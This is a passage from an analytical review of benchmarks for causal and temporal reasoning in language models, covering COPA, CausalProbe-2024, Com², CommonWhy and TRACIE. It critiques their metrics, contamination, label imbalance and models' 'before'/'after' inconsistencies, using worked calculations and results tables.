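| Heat conducts copper | (0.40 + 0.50) / 7 = 0.129 | 0.029 |
| Copper heated | (0.40 + 0.40) / 6 = 0.133 | 0.033 |
| Copper conducts | (0.40 + 0.10) / 6 = 0.083 | −0.017 |

The second explanation is nonsense, but it scores the same as the correct one because the formula ignores word order. The third repeats the cause and scores highest. Repeating the cause raises the score whenever the original strength is above zero, because it doubles the sum but less than doubles the number of words. The fourth explanation contains the essential fact but lowers the score, because "copper" and "conducts" have little association with burnt fingers.

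Gao and colleagues found that the fine-tuned LLaMA and FLAN-T5 sometimes repeated the events instead of explaining them, and this formula can reward such answers.

In Du and colleagues' own check, CEQ had a correlation of 0.247 with human judgements, compared with 0.032 for BLEU and 0.021 for ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with the recorded text. Even CEQ's correlation corresponds to only about 6% of the variation in the judgements. The paper also gives two CEQ scores for what appears to be the same GPT-2 model, 0.105 and 0.035. People scored 0.144, so GPT-2 looks fairly close to them on the first figure and far behind on the second. CEQ is based on word co-occurrence, which can help to identify explanations that are on topic but cannot establish whether they are true.

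### A plausible cause and the effect of an intervention

Knowing a plausible cause of an event is different from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Yang and colleagues use the "ladder of causation" from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. Its rungs are seeing (which things occur together), doing (what happens if someone acts) and imagining (what would have happened otherwise). In the usual notation, do(x) means that someone makes x happen, regardless of what would normally cause it.

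Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 100, and the streets are wet on exactly those days. People carry umbrellas on 36 of the rainy days and 4 of the dry ones.

p(wet streets given umbrellas) = 36 / 40 = 0.90

p(wet streets given do(umbrellas)) = 40 / 100 = 0.40

The first figure is for days when people happened to carry umbrellas, and the second is for a city that makes everyone carry one every day. Requiring or banning umbrellas doesn't change the weather, so the streets would be wet just as often either way. Umbrellas therefore have no effect on whether the streets are wet, despite the strong association.

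An item in COPA's format could test part of this distinction by listing rain and umbrellas as possible causes of wet streets. Both are associated with wet streets, so a model could not choose by association alone. COPA's published examples are easier. In one, the wrong option is a hole in a sock, which has little to do with a broken toe. Neither dataset includes questions about how large an effect is. Cui and colleagues' survey of commonsense causality gives the example of someone who slips on a banana peel, when the real cause may have been the wet or oily road beneath it. In a two-option item, the peel would be either right or wrong, and the score would not measure how much it contributed.

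Yang and colleagues place COPA and e-CARE on the lowest rung because models can answer by retrieving knowledge they already have. That seems a little strict for an item such as "I tipped the bottle", which concerns the result of an action. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, also separate choosing a plausible cause or effect from answering questions of the form "What if I do…?". But they use "intervention" for any action introduced into a described situation, without the statistical meaning of do(x). Some of COPA's effect items come close to being questions about interventions in that looser sense. Unlike the umbrella example, these items still do not require a model to separate the action's effect from that of other causes.

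Choosing the better of two causes is also easier than judging whether a causal link exists. Gao and colleagues paired each COPA premise with each of its alternatives and asked GPT-4 whether the two events were causally related. GPT-4 accepted 97.9% of the pairs with the correct alternative but rejected only 38.5% of the pairs with the wrong one. Some of these errors are debatable, because a wrong alternative only has to be less plausible than the correct one. In one item, a man falls unconscious and the wrong alternative is that an assailant took his wallet, but both events could easily be parts of the same attack.

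Zhao and colleagues report that recent models do very well on short causal choices but much worse when they have to grade the strength of several causes in a longer text. Estimating effects from data is a separate task, which newer benchmarks test directly. *CausalDS* (2026), which tests AI agents on data analysis, measures how far their numerical answers are from the correct values. GPT-6 came first on one of its leaderboards, with a pass rate of 96.1% and a median relative error of 0.084, compared with 81.0% and 0.223 for GPT-5.5. COPA probably wouldn't show this difference, since GPT-4 already scored 98.1% on it in 2023.

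## Causal tests built from recent news and new material

COPA and e-CARE have been public for years, so contamination may have raised models' scores on them. A model may also be able to answer COPA's question about the broken toe without having seen it, because the model has often read that heavy objects hurt the feet they land on. Deleting test items from the training data would stop a model from recalling them but would not remove this general knowledge.

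People use such knowledge too, so relying on it is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when researchers take the score as evidence that a model can work out causal links it has not read about. Chi and colleagues distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. Level-1 reasoning retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or from the text it is given. Level-2 reasoning uses that knowledge to deduce causal links, including new ones. They argue that language models can only do level-1 reasoning, and they built a test from 2024 news to check this.

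Part of their argument is theoretical. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, but sentences often mention effects before causes. In their example, Jack learned a programming language at home because he could not go to school, which had closed because of the rain. The sentence mentions the rain last even though it caused everything else, so predicting the next token does not by itself teach a model causal order. They also accept that a model can learn the right order from the many other ways people describe similar events, so experiments have to settle the question.

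### Estimating what a model has seen

Few companies publish their training data, so researchers have to estimate contamination indirectly. Chi and colleagues used a method called Min-K% Prob. It assumes that unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and that familiar text contains fewer of them:

Min-K% score = average log-probability of the K% least probable tokens

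With K = 20, the score for a ten-token sentence is the average log-probability of its two least probable tokens. If those log-probabilities are −7 and −5, the score is −6. If the model had memorised the sentence, they might be −2 and −1, for a score of −1.5. The evaluator counts a text as seen when its score is above a chosen threshold.

Chi and colleagues report these averages with the sign reversed, so a higher number means less probable text. For Llama 3 8B, with K = 10, the averages are 16.6 for COPA, 14.5 for e-CARE, and 9.0 and 9.7 for the two main versions of their own test. Under the method's assumption, lower numbers mean more familiar text, so the model would appear to have seen the 2024 news and not COPA. Chi and colleagues instead take the lower numbers as a sign that their test is fresher.

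Neither reading is convincing, because a difference in style could produce the whole gap. A COPA premise is a short sentence with nothing before it, while the news items include a paragraph of context that makes later words easier to predict. The method also requires the model's probabilities, so Chi and colleagues could not apply it to GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Opus. It detects only familiar wording, so it would miss a causal link that a model learned from other sentences.

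Dates are better evidence because they show that the news articles cannot be in the models' training data. For the four models Chi and colleagues tested, that data ends between September 2021 and August 2023, and the articles date from January to April 2024. The training data may still cover similar events, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge.

### CausalProbe-2024

The test, CausalProbe-2024, draws on articles from the BBC and the Guardian. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the items, and each has a short context, a question about a cause or an effect, and a list of options. There are three versions:

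- For CausalProbe-E, the easy version, GPT-3.5 imitated an example from an older set of causal questions.
- For CausalProbe-H, the hard version, it summarised each article, listed the causes and effects, made up some false ones and combined them into a question.
- For CausalProbe-M, GPT-4o mini wrote questions with between one and four correct options.

The easy and hard versions have 3,461 items each. One published item looks like this, with the context condensed:

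| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Context | The mayor of Peterborough admits using ChatGPT to help write his speeches. The council is considering an AI strategy and ethical guidelines. |
| Question | What is the result of the mayor using ChatGPT? |
| Gold answer | Improved efficiency in speechwriting for the mayor. |
| Distractors | Increased public engagement with civic events; an AI strategy by the council; ethical guidelines for AI use in the council |

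The news was from 2024, but the idea that a writing tool saves time is older, so a model could choose the gold answer by level-1 reasoning, without using the context. A causal link can be familiar even when the article describing it is recent.

Chi and colleagues compared the results with those on COPA, e-CARE and CausalNet, a set of scenarios written by a language model. The numbers of options in the table come from their published examples. The figures in brackets are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1.

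| Test | Options | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2 | 75.2% (0.50) | 93.7% (0.87) | 94.8% (0.90) | 99.1% (0.98) |
| e-CARE | 2 | 68.4% (0.37) | 77.8% (0.56) | 81.4% (0.63) | 86.1% (0.72) |
| CausalNet | 3 | 67.3% (0.51) | 85.7% (0.79) | 89.7% (0.85) | 93.3% (0.90) |
| CausalProbe-E | 4 | 61.6% (0.49) | 71.5% (0.62) | 73.2% (0.64) | 75.8% (0.68) |
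| CausalProbe-H | 4 | 56.5% (0.42) | 65.2% (0.54) | 67.1% (0.56) | 69.2% (0.59) |

### Why the scores fell

Chi and colleagues conclude that the models did worse mainly because the material was new. They point out that news is close to everyday life and contains few technical terms, so the items should not be harder in other ways.

The table gives several reasons to doubt this. Some of the drop comes from having more options. After rescaling, three of the four models did better on CausalProbe-E than on e-CARE, and only Claude 3 Opus did worse. Nor do scores fall steadily with freshness, as the paper claims, because every model except Llama 2 did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, even before rescaling. (Chi and colleagues suspect that CausalNet resembles ChatGPT's training data.)

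Every model scored five to seven points lower on the hard version than on the easy one. Both versions use the same articles, so the difference must come from how GPT-3.5 wrote the questions rather than from how recent the articles are.

Some questions are also faulty. In one context, a surge of interest in AI has led to more media coverage. The question is what the surge resulted in "in terms of media coverage", but more coverage isn't an option. The gold answer is that the media have a greater responsibility to report accurately, and the distractors include more balanced reporting, which appears in the context only as something experts want.

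Human answers help show how much such faults matter. Seventeen volunteers with at least a master's degree each answered 20 questions from the hard version and averaged 87%. Chi and colleagues then selected the 13 who had done well enough, gave each of 260 questions to three of them, and kept the 232 questions that at least two answered correctly. Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3% on these, four points more than on the full hard version, while Llama 2 scored slightly lower. Bad questions explain a few points of the drop but not most of it. Claude still missed more than a quarter of the questions that most volunteers could answer, which is evidence of a weakness in the models of the time. These results do not show whether fresh material, misleading options or careless reading of the context caused the errors.

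On CausalProbe-M, the models struggled to find the exact set of correct options. When Chi and colleagues also accepted incomplete answers with no wrong options, GPT-3.5 scored about 75% and Claude about 85%. Most of these items have two or three correct options out of four, so picking one option at random would succeed on 50% to 75% of them, which makes the scores less encouraging than Chi and colleagues find them.

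### Newer models and 2024 news

News from early 2024 is no longer new to current models. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) used language models such as GPT-5 to turn each of 1,200 items from CausalProbe-H into four tasks, including answering the original question and judging whether a chain of causes is valid. Each task also has versions that are reworded, add irrelevant details, or replace a real name with an invented word. Human checkers kept 8,920 of the resulting items in the final test set. The table shows five of the 18 models, and its first two columns average over all these versions.

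| Model | Original question | Judging a causal chain | All tasks, unaltered wording | All tasks, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8% | 59.5% | 69.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 56.0% | 70.8% | 74.5% |
| Grok 4 | 99.4% | 76.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 50.6% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.3% | 42.7% | 51.7% | 53.1% |

Li and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores on the original question to the presence of 2024 news in the training data. This may be part of the explanation. Mixtral, which came out in 2023, before the articles, scored much lower, but it is also a far weaker model. If GPT-5.1 averages 99.9% over all versions, it must also have answered almost every question with an invented name correctly, although its training data could not have included news about a made-up person. The other details in the question might still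 have matched a story in that data. The human checks and the worked examples in the prompt may also have made the task easier.

Across all four tasks, 17 of the 18 models did better with invented names than with the original wording. Li and colleagues infer that familiar names lead models to answer from memory instead of from the context. This is plausible, but it would mean that memory lowered the scores overall, which does not fit well with the idea that contamination inflated them.

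They also conclude from the low scores on causal chains that models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker. Guessing on a yes-or-no judgement should give about 50%, and several strong models scored slightly less, including GPT-5 at 49.3%. A language model made the false chains by altering true ones, so some of them may not be clearly false.

### Finding the direct cause in a pile of reports

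Supplying the facts also reduces the role of memory. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in abductive event reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation for an event. A system receives a collection of news reports and an event, and must choose the event's direct causes from four options. Any number of the options can be correct, and one may be "none of the others".

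The 2,831 questions cover 60 topics in the news between 2016 and 2025. Each topic comes with about 20 documents, or 28,000 tokens, and some are there only to distract. In one item, the event is that videos of the assassination of Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister, circulated on social media. The correct option is that a man fired twice at Abe. The wrong options are that the gunman used a handmade gun, that security arrested him, and that Abe had taken a government post in the early 2000s.

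The organisers define a direct cause as one that triggers the event, as opposed to a background condition. For example, heavy rain is a direct cause of a flood, while a warming climate is a background condition. People do not always agree on this distinction. Three annotators labelled each pair of events as having no causal relation, a moderate one or a strong one, and their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The organisers discarded pairs on which all three disagreed.

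The scoring penalises wrong options more than missing ones. If B and D are correct, a system gets 1 point for answering B and D, 0.5 for B alone, and 0 for any answer that includes A or C. In the training and development items, 56% of questions have a single correct option. With that mix, a system that always named exactly one correct cause would score 0.78, and one that picked a single letter at random would score about 0.27.

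There were 122 registered participants, and the final ranking lists 19 systems, with scores from 0.30 to 0.95. The winning team, AILS-NTUA, searched the documents for relevant passages, had a language model reason about them several times, then corrected inconsistent answers. The next two teams scored 0.91 and 0.90. A much simpler approach, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on the training questions with the options shuffled, reached 0.88. Since annotators agreed only moderately, training probably helped by teaching the model how they distinguished direct causes from background.

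Models commonly erred by choosing background conditions or related events that shared names with the target, and by selecting one option too many. Some teams found that chain-of-thought reasoning made answers worse because models used it to justify a false cause.

A pilot study on 200 questions partly separates finding evidence from using it. When short summaries replaced the full documents, GPT-4's score rose only from 68.7 to 70.4, while the open model Qwen-2.5-72B rose from 53.7 to 60.7. Long and noisy documents were therefore an obstacle for Qwen, but GPT-4 still missed most of the points it had missed with the full documents. Unless the summaries left out something important, those remaining losses come from judging causes or from disagreeing with the annotators about which causes are direct. The topics are often old news, so Cao and colleagues' task does not rule out contamination.

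### Questions built from causal graphs

Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Com²*, avoid published stories in their main set and generate everyday scenarios instead. A causal graph here is a set of events with arrows from causes to effects. GPT-4o mini proposed events and extended them into chains of five, such as an accident and its later consequences. It then altered the chains and wrote 500 questions of each of five types:

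| Type | What the model has to choose | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 3.1 8B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The long-term outcome of an event | 80.6% | 83.6% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| Decision | All the actions that would prevent a bad outcome | 66.4% | 65.2% | 58.0% | 32.6% |
| Transition | The outcome, when a tempting chain of steps goes astray | 48.4% | 48.8% | 47.0% | 47.8% |
| Intervention | The outcome after a sudden extra event | 32.2% | 33.8% | 30.4% | 30.0% |
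| Counterfactual | The outcome if a past event had been different | 68.8% | 72.4% | 71.4% | 66.6% |

All 16 models scored between 24% and 34% on intervention questions. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that models think too narrowly and struggle with unexpected turns. But Llama 3.1 8B oddly does about as well as GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and a fault in the questions could explain this. According to the paper, the questions use the end of one chain as the correct answer and the end of another as a distractor. The prompt that generated the chains, however, told GPT-4o mini to end both with the same event. If it did, the two options would be indistinguishable.

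People scored 92% on the main set, but they could see the causal graphs and the models could not. Their score therefore shows that the gold answers mostly match the graphs. It doesn't show that the questions are easy for someone who sees only the text.

The decision scores depend heavily on how a model handles questions with several correct options, because one wrong choice gives zero. Gemma 2 9B and the larger Gemma 2 27B scored within a point of each other on direct questions, but 12.0% and 60.3% respectively on decisions. Such a large gap on one type of question suggests a problem with the format more than ignorance of causes.

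A harder set uses detective stories, with 418 questions each on decisions, interventions and counterfactuals. In the intervention questions, the key clue is added and the model must say who committed the crime. GPT-4o scored 56.1% on these, compared with 32.2% on the everyday interventions, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that models remember the stories. Com² therefore does not separate missing knowledge from faulty inference. A model could fail an item because it does not know a typical consequence, because it ignores the added event, or because the item is ambiguous.

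### Missing facts or faulty inference

A model's final answer rarely shows why it failed, as Zhao and colleagues point out. One way to find out is to keep the inference the same and vary how well known the facts are. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) does this with 15,000 questions about particular people, places and events, such as why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. The recorded answers are that she is not a South Korean citizen, that she was born in 2003, after he took office in 1979, and that he was not elected by popular vote.

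To answer, a model needs facts about An and Choi as well as general rules, such as that nobody can vote before being born. The researchers first had GPT-5.1 propose new rules based on existing datasets, and two people removed the unsound ones. The researchers then turned the rules into question templates and filled them with names from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Finally, two people checked the facts for other valid answers. Models answer in their own words, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer matches a recorded one.

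Half of the questions concern well-known entities and half concern obscure ones, with the same rules in both halves.

| Model | Well known | Obscure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% | 0.7 |

Since the rules are the same, missing facts best explain the differences. The differences are small, and for o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 they could be chance. They give only a rough minimum for the errors caused by missing knowledge, because a model may also lack facts about well-known people. The remaining errors are therefore not necessarily faulty inferences. Some answers marked wrong may also be good ones that nobody recorded, since a why-question can have many good answers.

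Toroghi and colleagues also tested a method in which GPT-5.1 drafts an answer and then corrects its claims against Wikidata. This raised its score on well-known entities by 1.8 points and lowered it on obscure ones by 0.9 points. If missing facts were the main problem, access to Wikidata should have helped more, particularly with obscure entities, although the method may have looked up the wrong facts. Even answers that GPT-4o judged correct often contained false claims, so a model can give a valid reason and still get facts about the person wrong.

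A more direct test would be to ask the same model each question with and without the relevant facts. Chi and colleagues did something similar with CausalProbe-2024, and adding the news context raised scores considerably. Errors that disappear when the model has the context are mostly due to missing information, and those that remain are due to faulty inference or flawed questions. CommonWhy already lists the Wikidata facts needed for each question, so it would be easy to run the same comparison there.

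## TRACIE: the time order of events a story leaves unstated

Some of CommonWhy's answers depend on dates in Wikidata. Everyday stories rarely include dates, and they leave out many events. If a story mentions that Tom's braces came off, a reader knows that a dentist fitted them earlier, even if the story doesn't say so. An event that a story implies but doesn't mention is called an implicit event. TRACIE (from "temporal closure inference") tests whether a model can tell when implicit events happened relative to the events the story mentions.

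### Building an item from a story

Zhou, Richardson and colleagues introduced TRACIE in *Temporal Reasoning on Implicit Events from Distant Supervision* (2020). They took stories from ROCStories, the collection behind the Story Cloze Test. Each item is a story and a statement that the model labels true or false. One published item has these parts, with the story condensed:

| Part of the item | Text |
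|---|---|
| Story | Tom is afraid of getting braces, but his dentist reassures him. He wears them for a while, and once they come off he is glad he had them. |
| Implicit event | Tom avoids foods he can't eat with braces |
| Point to compare | starts |
| Relation | before |
| Explicit event | the braces are removed |
| Gold answer | True |

Changing "before" to "after" produces a second item whose gold answer is false. "Starts" and "ends" refer to the implicit event, whose start or end is compared with the start of the explicit event. Annotators find an explicit event's start easier to place than its end. In another item, the statement is that the adults' laughter at the jokes ends before the family watches Spongebob. This would be true only if the adults had stopped laughing before the family began to watch, so the gold answer is false. If two events start together, the cause counts as earlier.

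One annotator per story wrote five implicit events and, for each, picked the explicit events nearest its start and its end, which gave ten comparisons. A program then extracted the story's other events and randomly paired each implicit event with two of them, which gave ten more. Four annotators chose "before" or "after" for every comparison, and the researchers kept the majority answer and dropped comparisons without enough agreement. Two researchers also checked items with ambiguous verbs such as "have" and corrected 5% of the "ends" items. When the researchers answered 100 items themselves, their agreement was 94%, and after discussing their differences they matched the gold answer on 98%.

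TRACIE has about 5,400 items, with 20% for training and 80% for testing, the reverse of the usual split. Zhou and colleagues argue that no training set could cover all the common sense the task requires, so the training items only need to show a model what the task is.

### Uneven labels and whole stories

The definitions make some answers more common than others. An implicit event that starts after the explicit event starts must also end after that point, while one that starts earlier can end before or after it. "Ends after" is therefore true in two of the three possible arrangements, and it was true for 70% of the training items that used it. Choosing the more common answer each time scores 57.3% on start times, 69.8% on end times and 64.1% overall.

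To remove this advantage, the researchers deleted training items at random until true and false were equally common for each type of statement. They did not change the test items. In the table, T5 and RoBERTa are general language models fine-tuned on TRACIE, and BiLSTM is a type of network that predates the transformer. PtnTime and SymTime are the researchers' own systems.

| System | Original training labels | Balanced training labels | Whole stories right, original labels |
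|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 64.1% | 50.0% | 18.1% |
| BiLSTM | 59.1% | 50.9% | 10.9% |
| T5-large | 75.4% | 67.9% | 22.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 78.4% | 71.3% | 26.1% |
| PtnTime | 79.3% | 76.6% | 31.0% |
| SymTime | 80.6% | 78.9% | 32.0% |

The BiLSTM fell to chance level, so it had learned little beyond the label frequencies. The larger models' drops are harder to interpret because balancing the labels also left fewer training items. RoBERTa lost 3.4 points on start times and 10.2 on end times, which is consistent with relying on label frequencies, since the end-time labels were more uneven. T5-large lost about 7.5 points on both, which the smaller training set could explain just as well.

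The last column is story-wide exact match, the share of stories for which a system gets every item right. SymTime scores 32.0%, well below its 80.6% accuracy, because one mistake is enough to fail a story. The 32.0% is less impressive given that a system can get 18.1% without reading anything. If every story had 20 items and errors were independent, a system with 80.6% accuracy would get only about 1% of stories entirely right, so SymTime's errors must cluster in certain stories, or many stories must have far fewer items.

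A measure like this depends heavily on how many answers must all be right. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) reports the same effect when models sort historical events. As the lists grew, models almost stopped producing perfect orders, but the correlation between their order and the correct one stayed fairly high.

### Calculating when an event ends

Text often mentions when something started and seldom when it finished. SymTime therefore calculates end times from two things that are easier to learn: how far apart two events start, and how long events last. For events e₁ and e₂:

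dist(e₁, e₂) = start₁ − start₂

dur(e₁) = end₁ − start₁

In TRACIE, e₁ ends before e₂ if end₁ < start₂. Since end₁ = start₁ + dur(e₁), this is the same as

start₁ + dur(e₁) < start₂

and subtracting start₂ from both sides gives the rule:

dist(e₁, e₂) + dur(e₁) < 0

Suppose Tom wore his braces for 78 weeks and e₂ is their removal. All numbers in this example are invented and are in weeks.

| Event e₁ | dist | dur | Sum | Result |
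|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dentist fits the braces | −78 | 0.01 | −77.99 | Ends before the removal |
| Tom is this dentist's patient | −78 | 200 | 122 | Ends after the removal starts |
| Tom avoids toffee | −78 | 78 | 0 | No answer |

In the last row, one event ends exactly as the other starts, so the sum is zero. Zhou and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

The real system uses seven units of time, numbered from 0 (minutes or less) to 6 (decades or more), rather than weeks. Its two parts, both based on T5-large, assign a probability to each unit, and SymTime takes the average. If the distance is 80% likely to be months (4) and 20% likely to be years (5), its size is 4.2. It gets a minus sign if e₁ probably starts first. If the duration is 70% likely to be hours (1) and 30% likely to be days (2), it is 1.3. The sum is −2.9, so e₁ ends before e₂. Adding unit numbers isn't proper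 arithmetic, but the answer depends only on the sign, which will usually be right if the two lengths belong to different units. The sign is less reliable when they belong to the same unit, as they may well in a story that takes place in one afternoon.

The training data for these estimates came from distant supervision, which uses text that nobody has labelled by hand. One program collected 2.8 million pairs of events from Wikipedia sentences containing "before" or "after". Another collected 700,000 pairs by using dates to compare events in different sentences. If someone went to a park on 1 January and wrote a review of the trip on the 10th, the visit came first, by a matter of weeks. The duration part was trained on about a million events with stated lengths.

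PtnTime is the part that estimates start times, used without the rule. With balanced labels, adding the rule raised accuracy on end times from 73.2% to 77.0%, but on start times only from 80.6% to 81.2%, so most of the gain was on end times, where the rule applies. SymTime scored 78.9% overall. Without training on TRACIE, it scored 74.9%, more than any of the general models trained on the balanced items.

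The dates were much more useful than the words "before" and "after". PtnTime scored 79.9% on start times when it learned from dates alone and 63.7% when it learned from the within-sentence pairs alone, which is below the 68.1% that T5-large scored without either. This may be because reporting bias could make pairs joined by "before" or "after" poor examples of the usual order.

### Answering without the story

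TRACIE also has a partial-input test, in which the model sees the statement but not the story. The results should be read differently from those for Story Cloze, where a system could succeed by noticing how people write wrong endings, because some TRACIE statements can be judged from common knowledge. For example, people know that a dentist fits braces before removing them. Zhou and colleagues judged that 65% of the items could be answered correctly from the statement alone. A person who knew those answers and guessed the rest would score 65% + 35% / 2 = 82.5%.

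| | With the story | Without the story |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 67.9% | 52.6% |
| PtnTime | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| SymTime | 78.9% | 75.3% |
| People | 98% | 82.5% (estimate) |

All three systems were trained on balanced labels. T5-large scored close to chance without the story, so the statements probably contain few artifacts that a model can learn from such a small training set. PtnTime and SymTime are built on T5-large and add knowledge of how long events take and which usually come first. The score of 75.3% without the story therefore looks more like legitimate use of prior knowledge than exploitation of artifacts.

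Still, a test of story understanding should reward reading the story. Reading it added 3.6 points to SymTime's score and would add about 15 to a person's. The researchers acknowledge that their systems made less progress on the 35% of items that require building a timeline from several events. SymTime's 78.9% therefore mainly measures how well it has learned the usual order of events.

### Later models and the pull of "false"

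*TIMEBENCH* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines ten tests of reasoning about time. It includes 500 randomly chosen TRACIE test items.

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, chain of thought | Few-shot | Few-shot, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.8% | 58.0% | 62.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.4% | 52.0% | 55.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.0% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 67.0% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 64.0% | 55.0% | | |

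The Llama figures come from the chat version in the zero-shot columns and the base version in the few-shot ones. With 500 items, differences of less than about four points could be chance. Most of the models that Chu and colleagues tested scored little above 50%, and even GPT-4 did worse than T5-large trained with the original labels. They list human accuracy as 82.5%, but in the original paper that is the estimate for people who cannot see the story. The gap between models and people is therefore about 15 points larger than the table shows.

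GPT-4 could surely have stated that dentists fit braces before removing them, and a second study suggests why it still scored so low. In *Unveiling Divergent Inductive Biases of LLMs on Temporal Data*, Kishore and He (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two versions of each TRACIE statement, one with "before" and one with "after". Exactly one of each pair is true, so giving both the same answer is a contradiction. GPT-3.5 did this in 83.3% of pairs and GPT-4 in 67.1%. When GPT-4 did it, the answer was "false" 92% of the time.

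These figures put an upper limit on accuracy, because a model that gives the same answer, such as "false", to both versions gets exactly one right. If GPT-4 did this in 67.1% of pairs and got every other pair right, it would score 67.1% / 2 + 32.9% = 66.5%. The same calculation gives 58.4% for GPT-3.5. All the TimeBench scores for the two models fall below these limits, though GPT-4's best score is only just below. The two studies used different releases and prompts, so the match may be partly coincidence. But a strong preference for one answer could account for much of GPT-4's low score, even if it could often identify the order.

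Kishore and He also report that GPT-4 prefers "before" when asked to choose between "before" and "after". Their counts hardly support this for TRACIE, where GPT-4 chose "before" for 58% of the pairs and "before" was the gold answer for 58%. This version of the task also removes the distinction between "starts" and "ends", so both answers can be right for an event that starts before another and ends after it.

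### When "before" becomes "after"

The same problem appears when the story or article mentions both events. In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built 224 pairs of yes-or-no questions, with the two questions in each pair differing only in "before" or "after". Given a few worked examples, GPT-4 gave contradictory answers in 27.2% of pairs, answering both questions the same way, and got both right in 67.4%. It got both wrong in the other 5% or so, which means most of its failures were contradictions. Llama 65B gave contradictory answers in 60.4% of pairs.

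*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) tested models on whether one event from Wikipedia's year pages happened before another. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 scored about 50%, although they were quite good at giving the year of a single event. A model can therefore know the facts and still answer wrongly in this format.

Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, tried to make models use their knowledge of the opposite answer. The model first rewrites the question, for example by changing "after" to "before". It answers the new question, then answers the original while taking both into account. The table gives results on TRACIE with three worked examples in the prompt.

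| Model | Accuracy, direct answer | Pairs with an error | Accuracy, new method | Pairs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.6% | 38.2% | 82.5% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9% | 29.6% | 86.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 27.0% | 85.8% | 17.6% |

GPT-4o (2024) did about as well when answering directly as SymTime had in 2020. Ordinary chain of thought barely changed its accuracy (80.2%), while the new method helped every model.

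Kim and Hwang call the "pairs with an error" figure inconsistency, but it also counts pairs in which both answers are wrong and the model doesn't contradict itself. Llama 3 8B answered the full test set, so we can roughly estimate how many of its pairs were contradictory, assuming that every item has its partner. Answering directly, it made 85 errors per 100 pairs, and 75 pairs had at least one error. About 10 pairs therefore had two errors, and the other 65 had a contradiction. With the new method, it made 62 errors per 100 pairs, spread over about 40 pairs, so about 23 pairs had two errors and 17 had a contradiction.

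On these figures, the method removed most of the contradictions, but the number of pairs that Llama got entirely backwards more than doubled. The same calculation does not work for the larger models, because they answered random samples, which may have split many pairs. Llama 3 70B got 13.5% of its answers wrong, so if all its pairs were complete, at least 13.5% of them would contain an error, and the 12.0% would be impossible.

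Contradictions of this kind may come from identifiable parts of the model. In *Temporal Token Matters*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced the consistency of time ordering to particular attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words as it processes a text. They improved performance by adjusting those heads.

### Ordering several events at once

A model can judge events two at a time without keeping a whole timeline in order. In *Time Tells*, Sun, Tong and colleagues (2025) had models and people put sentences from biographies into chronological order. On 30 passages with explicit dates, DeepSeek-Reasoner and QwQ-32B got the whole order right 63% of the time and GPT-4 60%, while each of three people did so 56% of the time. The gap between the best models and the people is only two passages. The human score is surprisingly low for sorting a few dated sentences,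 so some of the orders counted as correct may be debatable.

On another 70 passages, where phrases such as "eight years later" replaced some of the dates, the two best models scored 60% and 59%, and people's scores fell more than the models' did. But hiding a single year often made a model put the events in the wrong order. Models that do well on dated biographies may therefore do much worse on stories like those in TRACIE, which have almost no dates.

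The most recent results come from Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote 360 passages with few dates, most of them personal narratives set in Bangladesh, and selected between 8 and 78 events from each. Unlike TRACIE's implicit events, all of these appear in the text. For every pair of events, the model had to choose one of the 13 relations in Allen's interval algebra, such as "before", "overlaps" and "during", which together cover every way two stretches of time can be arranged. It had to label each pair in both directions, so if it wrote that A is before B, it also had to write that B is after A.

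| Model | Pairs answered | Contradictions | Accuracy on answered pairs | Always "before", same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.0% | 0.3% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 48.1% | 6.4% | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 57.7% | 21.3% | 56.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.5% | 37.6% | 58.5% | 62.4% |

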